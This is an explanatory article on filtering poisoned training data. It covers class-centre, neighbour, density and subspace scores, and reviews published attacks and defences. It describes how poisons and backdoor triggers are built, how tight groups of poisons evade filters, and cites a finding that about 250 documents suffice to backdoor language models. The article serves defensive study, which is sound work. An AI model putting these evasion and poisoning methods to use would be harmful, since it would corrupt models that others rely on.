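# Filtering poisoned training data by outlier scores, loss and training dynamics

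## What poisoned data is and how a filter removes it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model performs badly or gives an output of the attacker's choosing. These examples are called poisoned points, or poisons, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. Filtering, one of the oldest defences, means scoring every training point for how odd it looks, removing the highest scorers and training on the rest. Filters differ mainly in the score, which may use only the data or depend on how a model behaves as it learns each point.

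### Training, loss, gradients and features

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps over a set of examples, and one full pass over the set is called an epoch. Most experiments on filters use classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A common test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small colour training images in each of ten classes.

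Training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the model fits an example badly. For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a common loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·θᵀx), where x is the input as a list of numbers and θ holds the parameters. It is zero for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the point moves toward the wrong side. An example's loss trajectory is its loss recorded at each epoch.

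The per-example gradient is the gradient of a single example's loss with respect to the parameters θ. Training on that example moves θ in the opposite direction to this gradient. With the hinge loss, a badly fitted example moves θ in the direction y·x, and an example with zero loss leaves θ unchanged.

A trained network represents each input as an internal vector, called its features. In an image network, early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger patterns. Two photographs of birds can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar features in the later layers, so many filters measure the distance between those features.

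### Who poisons a dataset, and to what end

An attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that learns from its users, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Companies that buy data can also receive poisoned examples. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues consider a dishonest contributor to a crowdsourcing firm that collects examples from many people and sells them.

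Data from the open web is even easier to poison. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets such as LAION-400M, which is a list of image addresses with captions. Users download the pictures themselves, often long after the list was compiled. If a web domain on the list has expired, its next owner can serve any picture at the old address. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for $60. Wikipedia is also vulnerable, because its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. A vandal can edit a page minutes before it is copied, leaving moderators no time to undo the change.

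Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Since then, people have at least tried. In January 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers will follow them and collect faulty computer code.

Some attackers want to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs, which is called an indiscriminate attack. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to SpamBayes, a popular program that learns to recognise spam from labelled mail. Their "dictionary attack" used spam containing tens of thousands of everyday words, so that the program learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes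 misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends the victim spam full of a rival's company and product names so that the rival's bid will land in the spam folder. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the message's classification in 60% of trials.

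A backdoor attack makes a model give the output the attacker wants whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took pictures of aeroplanes, changed a single pixel near one corner and labelled them "bird". With 250 such poisons in CIFAR-10, the trained network still classified 92 to 93% of normal test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data would, but it assigned close to 90% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

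Those aeroplanes are dirty-label poisons, since anyone who looks at the pictures can see that the label "bird" is wrong. A clean-label poison has a label that a human checker would accept. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that overlays wavy stripes on images of a single class and leaves their labels unchanged. The network learns to associate the stripes with the class. Such poisons are harder to spot because their labels match their content.

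NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines clean-label poisoning by whether the attacker controls the labels rather than whether the labels are correct. The two definitions usually agree. Nelson's attack emails are clean-label under both, because the victim marks them as spam and they are spam. But the buyer of an expired domain can't change the captions and can still create an obvious mismatch by swapping the picture, so the label's correctness is what matters for filtering.

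### Score, threshold, removal, retraining

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out a procedure that nearly all filters follow in some form:

1. Compute from the whole training set, poisons included, whatever the score requires. This may be as simple as the average of each class or as costly as a fully trained network.
2. Give each point (x, y) a score s(x, y), higher for odder points.
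3. Choose a threshold and remove every point at or above it. The threshold may differ between classes.
4. Train the final model on what remains.

Step 3 relies on effective poisons standing out somehow, since a poison very similar to clean data would hardly change the model. This reasoning is plausible but can fail. Koh and colleagues built attacks in which the poisons lie close together and make each other look normal.

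Choosing the threshold is awkward because it means guessing how much of the data is poisoned. Koh and colleagues give the example of discarding the most unusual 5% of each class. Tran and colleagues assume an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and remove 1.5 times that number from every class, since the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Alex and colleagues drop 40% of the training set. In their CIFAR-10 test with several simultaneous attacks, about 8% of the images were poisoned, so at least four in five of the discarded images were clean.

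If the score comes from a trained network, that network has probably already learned the attack. Tran and colleagues therefore train the final network from random parameters, which roughly doubles the training compute.

### What attacker and defender have to work with

A filter that works under one set of assumptions about the attacker and defender may be useless under another. There are three assumptions about the defender to check in each test.

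*A clean reference set.* Alex and colleagues assume 250 examples known to be unpoisoned, few enough for trusted people to check by hand. Clean data can make a filter much more effective. Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that remove points far from their class centre, using a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When the defender knew the true centres, they could certify that no attack would push the error above 7%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. This comparison shows the best case for clean data, because 250 examples give only an estimate of the true centres.

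*The poisoning rate.* Defenders rarely know it, and Gao and colleagues count dependence on it as a weakness of most earlier filters.

*Control of training.* In Alex and colleagues' tests, the defender runs the whole training process and can record anything during it. Gao and colleagues consider a data seller that can train its own model to compute scores but can't control how its customers later train different models. The seller needs to clean the data once for all of those models.

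Studies also differ in the attacker they assume. Steinhardt and colleagues analyse one who can add points but not alter existing ones, and who knows both the clean data and the filter. They deliberately grant the attacker this much knowledge because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone works out the secret. An attack designed with knowledge of the filter is called an adaptive attack. Gao and colleagues describe a contributor who knows less and has no part in the training. Most tests also assume a single attack at a time, which Alex and colleagues consider unrealistic for data scraped from the internet.

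### Early filters

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The first filters followed within two years, and neither the attack nor the filters involved neural networks.

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues filtered the training data for anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat it as normal. The researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. These models then voted on whether each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic was abnormal. The researchers removed packets with too many "abnormal" votes and trained the final sensor on the rest. On one busy web server, a sensor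 named Anagram caught none of the attacks in the test traffic before its training data was cleaned. After cleaning, it caught all of them, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%.

The vote works only if each attack is brief enough to contaminate few of the slices. When Cretu and colleagues planted one attack packet in every slice and in the traffic to be cleaned, the sensor's detection rate for attacks on the same server fell to 29%.

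Nelson and colleagues proposed the other early filter, Reject On Negative Impact, which scores an email by how much it harms the classifier rather than how unusual it is. For each incoming email, it trains a small spam classifier on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares their mistakes on 50 held-out messages. It averages the difference over five random draws. Each dictionary-attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught all the attack emails and nothing else, but the trial was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages.

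The method failed against the targeted attack. That attack affects one future message that is not among the 50, so the test detects nothing unusual. A backdoor would pass for the same reason, since clean held-out messages do not contain the trigger. This became a pressing problem in 2017, when, according to NIST, the first backdoor poisoning attacks on image classifiers appeared.

### Four measures and the base rate

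A filter is measured by its detection rate, the share of poisoned points it removes, and its false positive rate, the share of clean points it removes. The model is measured after retraining by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and by the attack success rate, which is how often it gives the attacker's output on inputs made to cause it. For a backdoor, Alex and colleagues put the trigger on every test image outside the target class and count how many the model assigns to that class.

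A filter judged by a single metric can look much better than it is. In Alex and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a filter based on image frequencies achieved a low attack success rate only by discarding so much data that the retrained model did no better than chance.

Even a good pair of filter rates can hide a lot of waste when poison is rare. Take a training set of 50,000 points and a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate:

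| Poisoning rate | Poisons in the set | Poisons removed | Clean points removed | Poisons left | Poison among removed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 475 | 495 | 25 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 48 | about 500 | 2 or 3 | about 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The filter is equally good in all three rows. Only the amount of poison changes, and the clean points produce about 500 false alarms each time. Losing 1% of the clean data may reduce accuracy only slightly, unless the lost points are rare cases that the model needs. The false alarms are a bigger problem if someone has to inspect the removed points by hand, or wants to infer from them that an attack took place. The bottom row is probably the most common case, since Gao and colleagues note that most datasets in practice contain no poison.

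Whether the 25 survivors in the first row matter depends on how many poisons the attack needs. With a simple trigger, Gao and colleagues reached an attack success rate of about 97% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images; 25 may well be too few for that attack. But they also ran a clean-label attack called Narcissus at a rate of 0.05%, which is 25 of the 50,000 training images.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, including poisoned documents meant to teach them a backdoor that produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were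 not, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In this case, the filter from the table would probably succeed against 250 poisoned documents, leaving about a dozen. But it would also discard about 1.5 million of some 155 million clean documents, assuming they were as long as the poisoned ones. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 5,000 documents instead, and 250 would get through.

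This arithmetic is reliable only if the poisons that survive the filter are a random sample of all the poisons, which they seldom are. Gao and colleagues found that their filter was slightly weaker against two attacks that succeeded less often, and concluded that some of the poisons it missed were not contributing to the backdoor anyway. If so, the survivors are less dangerous than their number suggests. They can be more dangerous in an adaptive attack, because the attacker designs the poisons to pass the filter and still be effective.

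## Removing points far from their class centre: sphere and slab filters

The simplest scores need no trained network. The defender averages the training inputs with each label to get that class's centre, then measures how far each point lies from the centre of its labelled class. Two filters of this kind, the sphere and the slab, have simple enough geometry that researchers can work out the best attack against them.

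### The two scores

Write μ_y for the centre of class y and μ_−y for the centre of the other class. A point x with label y gets these scores:

- **Sphere:** ‖x − μ_y‖, the straight-line distance from x to its class centre.
- **Slab:** |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)|, the displacement of x from its class centre along the line joining the two centres, multiplied by the distance between the centres.

The sphere filter keeps points within a set distance of their class centre. The slab filter keeps points that lie between two parallel planes perpendicular to the line joining the two class centres. Koh and colleagues describe the sphere filter as treating all dimensions equally and the slab filter as treating only one direction as relevant.

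Suppose the positive class has its centre at (3, 0) and the negative class at (−3, 0), with a sphere radius of 4.5 and a slab limit of 18. The centres are 6 apart, so the slab limit allows a point to lie up to 18/6 = 3 from its class centre in either direction along the line joining the centres. The first coordinate of a positive point must then lie between 0 and 6.

| Point labelled positive | Distance to centre | Slab score | Result |
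|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 5 | 0 | fails only the sphere |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 24 | fails only the slab |
| (0.5, 3) | 3.9 | 15 | passes both |

Enough copies of the last point would still tilt the boundary. Under a classifier that uses only the first coordinate, θ = (1, 0), the point's hinge loss is 0.5, so training on it moves θ in the direction (0.5, 3). Nearly all of that movement adds weight to the second coordinate, which is the same for both centres.

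### Tests with the true centres

Steinhardt and colleagues applied both filters to the training data of a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. In their first experiments, the filters used the true class centres, which a real defender does not know. If an attack beats this ideal filter, that suggests any realistic filter is vulnerable too. The researchers set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean scores.

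Their attack repeatedly finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the damage from any attack that passes the filters. On the digit images, most of the poison ended up close to a single spot at the edge of the permitted region.

With the filters, test error stayed at or below 4% on two image datasets, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. One dataset contains 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, each with 784 pixels. The other, Dogfish, has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The filters did much worse on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, each represented by which of 89,527 words it contains. There, 3% poison raised the test error from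 12% to 23%.

The analysis behind these tests assumes that removing clean outliers barely changes the model. A defender using thresholds this strict would want to check that assumption.

A filter can limit the damage from poisoning because it limits how high a permitted point's loss can be under the clean model. Training minimises the total loss over clean data and poison together, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's total on the same data. That total is at most the clean loss plus the poisoning rate times the highest loss of any permitted point. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so this bound also limits the error. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this argument in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*

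In the worked example, the slab filter removes any point on the wrong side of the midpoint for its label. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate then has a loss of at most 1 on any poisoned point that gets through, so an attacker with 3% poison can add about three percentage points to the upper bound on the error. If the slab reached well past the midpoint, each poisoned point could have a much larger loss, and the bound would soon be useless.

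### Why the filters protect some datasets and not others

Suya and colleagues also measured how easy different datasets are to poison when the defender uses no filter. They ran several of the strongest known attacks at a 3% poisoning rate and recorded the worst result for each dataset. They then computed two ratios along the direction the clean classifier uses: the separation between class averages divided by the spread within classes, and the same separation divided by the range permitted points can cover.

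| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase from 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Poisoning barely raises the error on the 1s and 7s even without a filter, so at low poisoning rates much of their safety comes from the data rather than the filter. However, low error on clean data does not guarantee safety. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary cut the clean error to 0.2%, but poison still raised it by 33.1 points.

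Suya and colleagues found that the sphere and slab filters together reduced the poisoned error on the full Enron set only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters shrank the permitted range, which raised the last ratio in the table from 0.01 to 0.11, but they couldn't move the classes apart. The researchers present these ratios as correlates of vulnerability and don't settle whether they cause it.

The sphere filter is weak in large part because the data has many dimensions. Suppose each of a clean point's d coordinates varies independently around the class centre with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance to the centre is a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so a typical clean point lies about √d from its centre. For 784 coordinates that distance is 28, and a sphere with a much smaller radius would remove nearly all the clean data.

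A clean point covers that distance through small deviations in hundreds of coordinates. A poison can match the centre in every coordinate but one and deviate by the full 28 in that one, where clean points rarely deviate by more than 3. The slab blocks this in only one direction. For IMDB, which has 89,527 coordinates, the same calculation lets the poison deviate by about 299. Real coordinates are neither independent nor equally variable, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they are consistent with Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation for IMDB, that its many irrelevant words enlarge the permitted region without separating the classes any further.

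Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, rejected both filters as unviable because of the IMDB result. Their conclusion seems fair for word counts but too broad for data with well-separated classes.

### How poison moves the centre and turns the slab

A real defender usually has to compute the centres from data that already contains the poison. Suppose the poisons in one class all sit at the point x, and there are α of them for every clean point in that class. The computed centre is then

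(μ + αx) / (1 + α).

The poison pulls the class centre toward itself, which shrinks its distance from the centre by a factor of 1 + α. It also changes the line between the two centres, the direction the slab filter checks.

In the earlier example, suppose an attacker places positive-labelled poison at (−1, 5). With the true centres, this point is 6.4 from the positive centre and has a slab score of 24, so it fails both filters. Now suppose the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the whole clean set, all of it in the positive class. The two classes are equal in size, so α = 0.6. The positive centre moves from (3, 0) to about (1.5, 1.9), and the line between the centres turns by about 23 degrees. The poison now passes both filters comfortably, because it is only 4.0 from the positive centre and its slab score is 5.4. The slab score drops because the poison's sideways displacement now partly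 cancels its displacement toward the negative class.

Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the most harmful attack of this kind. It needs at most four poison locations, two in each class, and on MNIST nearly all the poison was at one of them. At 30% poison, the attack caused the 40% error on MNIST mentioned earlier and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The turned slab let the attacker place poison far outside the original permitted region, and the sphere alone was too loose to exclude that poison.

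At lower poisoning rates the effect is much weaker. With 3% poison, all in one class, the line in the example turns by less than 3 degrees and (−1, 5) still fails both tests. Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST and Dogfish remained safe up to 5% poison. Koh and colleagues compared an attack that recalculates the centres as it places its poison with one that treats them as fixed. On Enron at 3% poison, recalculating added only a few percentage points of error, while on MNIST at 30% it increased the damage from 1.1 points to 7.5. An attacker with a small share of the data therefore gains more from choosing harmful points inside the permitted region than from trying to move it.

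### Thresholds and robust centres

Steinhardt and colleagues suggest thresholds that discard 30% of the data, whereas Koh and colleagues discard 5% of each class in their tests of five filters. Discarding 30% instead of 5% tightens the slab far more than the sphere. In the idealised data with 784 coordinates, clean points all lie at nearly the same distance from their centre, so the sphere's radius shrinks only from about 29.1 to 28.4. Clean scores are much more spread out along the slab's single direction, so its limit falls from about 2 standard deviations to 1.

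The slab can help even at a mild threshold. With 1% poison on Dogfish, an attack by Koh and colleagues caused 5% error against the full set of filters and 8% when the defender left out the slab. But the slab removes points at both ends of the line, including the clean points nearest the other class, which matter most to a support vector machine because they largely determine where the boundary falls.

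Any percentile threshold discards clean data when the dataset contains no poison. Müller and colleagues argue that a good defence should not reduce the quality of an unpoisoned dataset.

A defender can also compute a centre that is harder to move. A single point placed far enough away can move the ordinary average any distance. The filter will then remove that point, but it will have scored all the others against the wrong centre. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate separately, solves this particular problem.

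The median does little against many moderate poisons in high dimension. In the idealised data, with poison equal to 3% of a class, each median moves by about 0.04 if every poison is slightly above the middle in every coordinate. Over 784 coordinates, these shifts combine into a distance of about 1.05. The same amount of poison placed at the sphere's edge would move the ordinary average by about 0.8, so the median is no improvement here.

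Statisticians have designed better estimators for high dimensions, and SEVER applies a similar idea to gradients. Steinhardt and colleagues caution that the guarantees for such methods cover only specific, sometimes sophisticated algorithms, and mainly concern asymptotic performance rather than the error to expect on a particular dataset.

### Models that learn from a stream

If a filter's centre updates as new data arrives, an attacker can move it gradually with points that the filter accepts. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that accepts any input within a radius r of one centre. Each accepted point moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them, where n is the number of points in memory. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant malicious input does best by adding points at distance r from the current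 centre, in the direction of that input. Each such point moves the centre by r/n.

If the detector keeps every point, n keeps growing and the steps get smaller, so the number of poisons needed grows exponentially with the distance. Starting with 1,000 points, an attacker would need about 147,000 poisons to move the centre by five radii. But such a detector is also slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. If the detector instead holds n fixed at 1,000, the steps stay the same size and 5,000 poisons are enough.

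Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic puts a strict cap on how far the centre can move. Clean points pull the centre back, more strongly the further it has moved. If the attacker sends 5% of the traffic and the detector accepts all the clean points, this pull balances the attacker's push when the centre has moved by about 5% of the radius.

The defender can avoid this problem by fixing the filter in advance on clean data. Wang and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied this setup for logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, updated after every example. The attacker knows the filter and tries to steer the parameters to a chosen target, such as the correct classifier with its answers reversed.

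As with the hinge loss, each point pushes the parameters in the direction y·x, so the attacker can send points along the direction from the current parameters to the target. Short points will do, so a filter fails quickly if its permitted region extends around the origin, where short points are available in every direction. Wang and Chaudhuri derive these conditions:

- **The sphere fails** if its radius exceeds the distance from the origin to either class centre. It holds, however many poisons arrive, if two things are true. Typical clean points of both classes must push the parameters away from the target. The radius must also be no larger than the length of either centre's projection onto the direction from the starting parameters to the target.
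- **The slab fails** if its limit exceeds |μ_y·(μ_+ − μ_−)| for either class, where μ_+ and μ_− are the positive and negative centres. It holds if the centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, the limit is no larger than that value for both classes, and the target requires the parameters to move backwards along the line from the negative centre to the positive one.

Between these cases, an attack can be fast, slow or impossible. In the worked example, both class centres are 3 from the origin, so the sphere needs a radius of 3 or less to stop an attacker from reversing the classifier, and a radius of 4.5 is too large. The slab limit of 18 is the largest that prevents this. However, the slab is guaranteed only to stop poison from moving the parameters backwards. It still lets through the poison at (0.5, 3), which pushes them sideways and slightly forwards.

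In experiments on four datasets, with poison amounting to 1.25% to 25% of the clean stream, the sphere filter worked at strict thresholds but failed at loose ones. The slab filter worked well at almost any threshold on breast cancer records, MNIST 1s and 7s, and pictures of bags and sandals. On IMDB reviews, which the researchers had compressed to 100 features, it failed at loose thresholds, as the sphere did. When both clean and poisoned points had to pass the filter, accuracy was usually best at moderate thresholds, because very strict ones left too little clean data to learn from.

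Wang and Chaudhuri then poisoned the data that the defender uses to set up the filter. They attacked the sphere filter by pulling a class centre toward the origin, and the slab filter by rotating the line between the centres. With one poisoned point for every five clean points in the set-up data, the sphere filter failed completely on three of the four datasets. The slab filter still had some threshold that gave high accuracy on every dataset. The researchers could find that threshold by comparing test accuracies, but a defender whose only data may be poisoned has no reliable way to do so.

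## Removing points by their neighbours or by the subspace they lie in

A class centre is a poor summary of a class that contains several distinct groups. If a spam collection holds adverts for pills and requests for bank details, the average email resembles neither, and a strange email halfway between the two groups is close to the centre. Other filters compare each point with its nearest neighbours, or with the directions in which the whole dataset varies. They still work on raw inputs such as pixels or word counts.

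### Neighbour, density and subspace scores

The simplest of these scores is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Koh and colleagues use k = 5, so a point with only four other points nearby still gets a high score.

This distance can be misleading when the data varies in density. Suppose clean points lie about 1 apart in one region and about 10 apart in another. A poison 5 away from the dense region then has a lower score than an ordinary point in the sparse one. The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. It estimates density as roughly the inverse of the distance to the nearest neighbours. Ordinary points in both regions then score about 1, and the poison scores about 5.

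The subspace filter assumes that clean data varies mainly in a few directions, as it does when neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. It computes the data's singular directions, which are perpendicular to one another and ranked by how much of the data's total squared length lies along each. Koh and colleagues keep just enough of the top directions to account for 95% of that total. If the columns of a matrix B hold these directions, the score is

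‖x − BBᵀx‖,

the length of the part of x that the top directions can't reproduce. For data close to a horizontal plane, the point (3, 4, 0.1) scores 0.1 and the point (3, 4, 2) scores 2. The formula does not involve the label, so flipping a point's label leaves its score unchanged.

### Neighbour filters with trusted data

These scores work well against an attacker who ignores them. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) gave the defender a clean, trusted reference set and fitted a separate detector to each class in it. They set each detector's threshold at a percentile of the trusted points' scores and removed any untrusted point that scored above it. Their attack moved each poisoned point to wherever it did the most harm, limited only by the range of valid feature values.

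The table gives the linear classifier's test error on two datasets, with thresholds at the 99th percentile. Spambase is a collection of emails described by 54 word features, and the other dataset is the 1s and 7s from MNIST.

| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
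| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted points | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

The local outlier factor did best on the emails and worst on the digits. Lowering its threshold to the 90th percentile, which removes more points, raised the digit error to 15.5%. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor digit results to the difficulty of estimating density in 784 dimensions. Plain distances worked better, even when measured to a random sample of only 20 points, which takes far less computation.

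However, the trusted sets were as large as the training sets, with 200 emails and 800 digits. A defender with that much trusted data could avoid the poison by training on the trusted data alone. The attack was also unusually easy to detect, because the points that most harm a linear classifier lie far from the clean data unless the attack is constrained to keep them close.

Flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails is a cruder attack, but it did more damage after filtering. Without a filter, it raised the Spambase error only to 18.0%. With the 20-point filter, the error was still 14.9%, compared with 11.6% for the optimised attack. The flipped emails were real, and on average they lay closer to the clean points of their new class than the optimised points did.

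### When a label disagrees with its neighbours

Detecting flipped labels requires a score that compares labels as well as positions. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the k nearest neighbours of each training point and count their labels. If the share with the most common label reaches a threshold η, they give the point that label instead of removing it. In most of their tests η was 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so the rule gave every point the most common label among its neighbours.

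The attack flipped one label at a time, always the one that most increased the classifier's error. With 20% of labels flipped, the error grew by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on MNIST 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error back to about the clean level on the breast cancer and Spambase data, and to slightly above it on MNIST. Without an attack, relabelling slightly reduced accuracy because it also changed some correct labels where the classes overlap.

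The trials were small, each with 100 training points and another 100 trusted points for choosing k. They also suited the method, because the most harmful flips tend to be far from the decision boundary, where nearly all the neighbours are clean and have the same label. Poisoned points that reinforce one another's labels are harder to correct, and the researchers left them for future work. With k = 10, eleven mislabelled points at one spot would each have ten neighbours with the same wrong label, so they would all keep it, and the method would change the label of a clean point among them to match.

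### Easily swayed and rigid detectors

Koh and colleagues divide detectors by how much a few points can change each one. They call the division intuitive rather than rigorous, but it explains which attacks work against which filter.

An attacker can easily evade the neighbour filter by placing poisons together. Six poisons at the same spot each have the other five as neighbours at distance zero, so they score as the most normal points in the dataset, however far they are from everything else.

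A subspace filter fails in a similar way, because the poison helps to determine the top directions. Suppose the weakest direction that the filter keeps has a total squared length of 5,000, and clean points barely vary along some other direction. One poison that extends 20 units along this other direction adds only 400 to its total, so the filter leaves the direction out and the poison's score is about 20. Thirty copies add 12,000, so the filter keeps the direction and the score of every copy falls to nearly zero. A tight group of poisons can also easily evade filters that remove points with high loss under a trained model, since a model that fits one member of the group fits them all.

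The sphere and slab filters are rigid because a small share of poison barely moves the class averages they depend on. But this also makes them predictable, so an attacker can compute the permitted region from the clean data and place the poison where it does the most harm within that region.

One attack can therefore exploit both weaknesses by putting a tight group of poisons inside the region that the rigid filters permit. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping does not weaken the attack against two-class support vector machines and logistic regression if the permitted region for each class is convex and fixed. Poisons placed at two distinct points, one per class, can then produce any model that the same number of more scattered poisons could.

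With the hinge loss, each poison that affects the model pushes the parameters in the direction y·x, so several such poisons with the same label have exactly the same combined effect on the parameters as an equal number of copies placed at their average. If the poisons lie in a convex region, so does their average. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker can add a little random noise that makes the copies distinct but leaves them close together.

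### Five filters against coordinated poison

Koh and colleagues tested this kind of attack on support vector machines protected by a sphere, slab, loss, subspace or nearest-neighbour filter. They ran each filter separately against the same poisoned points and scored the attack by the smallest error it caused under any filter.

With 3% poison, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. For Enron, this meant adding about 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean ones. On Dogfish the error rose from 1% to 8%, while on the MNIST 1s and 7s it barely changed, as expected from the guarantees for the sphere and slab.

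None of the earlier attacks tested in the study got past the filters in this way. Flipping labels in the Enron dataset raised the error by only 2 percentage points, even when the sphere was the only defence. An older method that moves each poisoned point separately could not push the error above 10%, even though the researchers had adapted it to keep the points inside the sphere and slab. It left the points scattered, which exposed them to the other filters.

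Having to pass the neighbour and subspace filters barely weakened the coordinated attack. The sphere filter was essential because without it the attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on Enron. A defender who had tested these filters only on the earlier attacks would have badly overestimated them.

### Stronger regularization can backfire

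Filtering can be combined with regularization, which adds a penalty such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss so that training favours small parameters. This limits how far any one point can move the model. Koh and colleagues varied λ on Enron from a tenth of the value the attacker expected to ten times that value. With the sphere filter in place, more regularization generally led to more error. They argue that a heavily regularized model can't fit both the poison and the clean emails, so it fits the clean ones less well. However, stronger regularization sometimes helped the loss filter catch more poison.

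Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) report more favourable results in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They poisoned up to 35% of the training data for logistic regression and small neural networks, and chose λ by the model's performance on 500 to 1,000 trusted images. The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison, and for logistic regression the error increased only moderately. When they fixed λ at the best value for clean data, the attack did much more damage.

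Carnerero-Cano and colleagues caution against comparing the two results directly, since the assumptions about the attacker differ. Their poison did not have to pass a filter and could take any valid pixel values. Still, both results are reasons not to raise λ as a precaution. A defender with some trusted data can use it to choose λ.

### Judging points one at a time

Koh and colleagues doubt that giving the filters a better model of normal data would be enough, because even a perfect model of the clean data can't always prevent poison from shifting the data's averages.

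In the idealised data with 784 independent coordinates, a point that is one standard deviation above the centre in every coordinate has the same distance from the centre and the same probability density as a typical clean point, but enough copies of it would shift the class average. The harm comes from many points lying in the same direction from the centre, which a score for each point's individual plausibility doesn't measure.

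*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) tested a filter based on DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points in dense regions into clusters and marks isolated points as outliers. The filter keeps only the largest cluster in each class, so it removes a small, tight group of poisoned points even though they have close neighbours.

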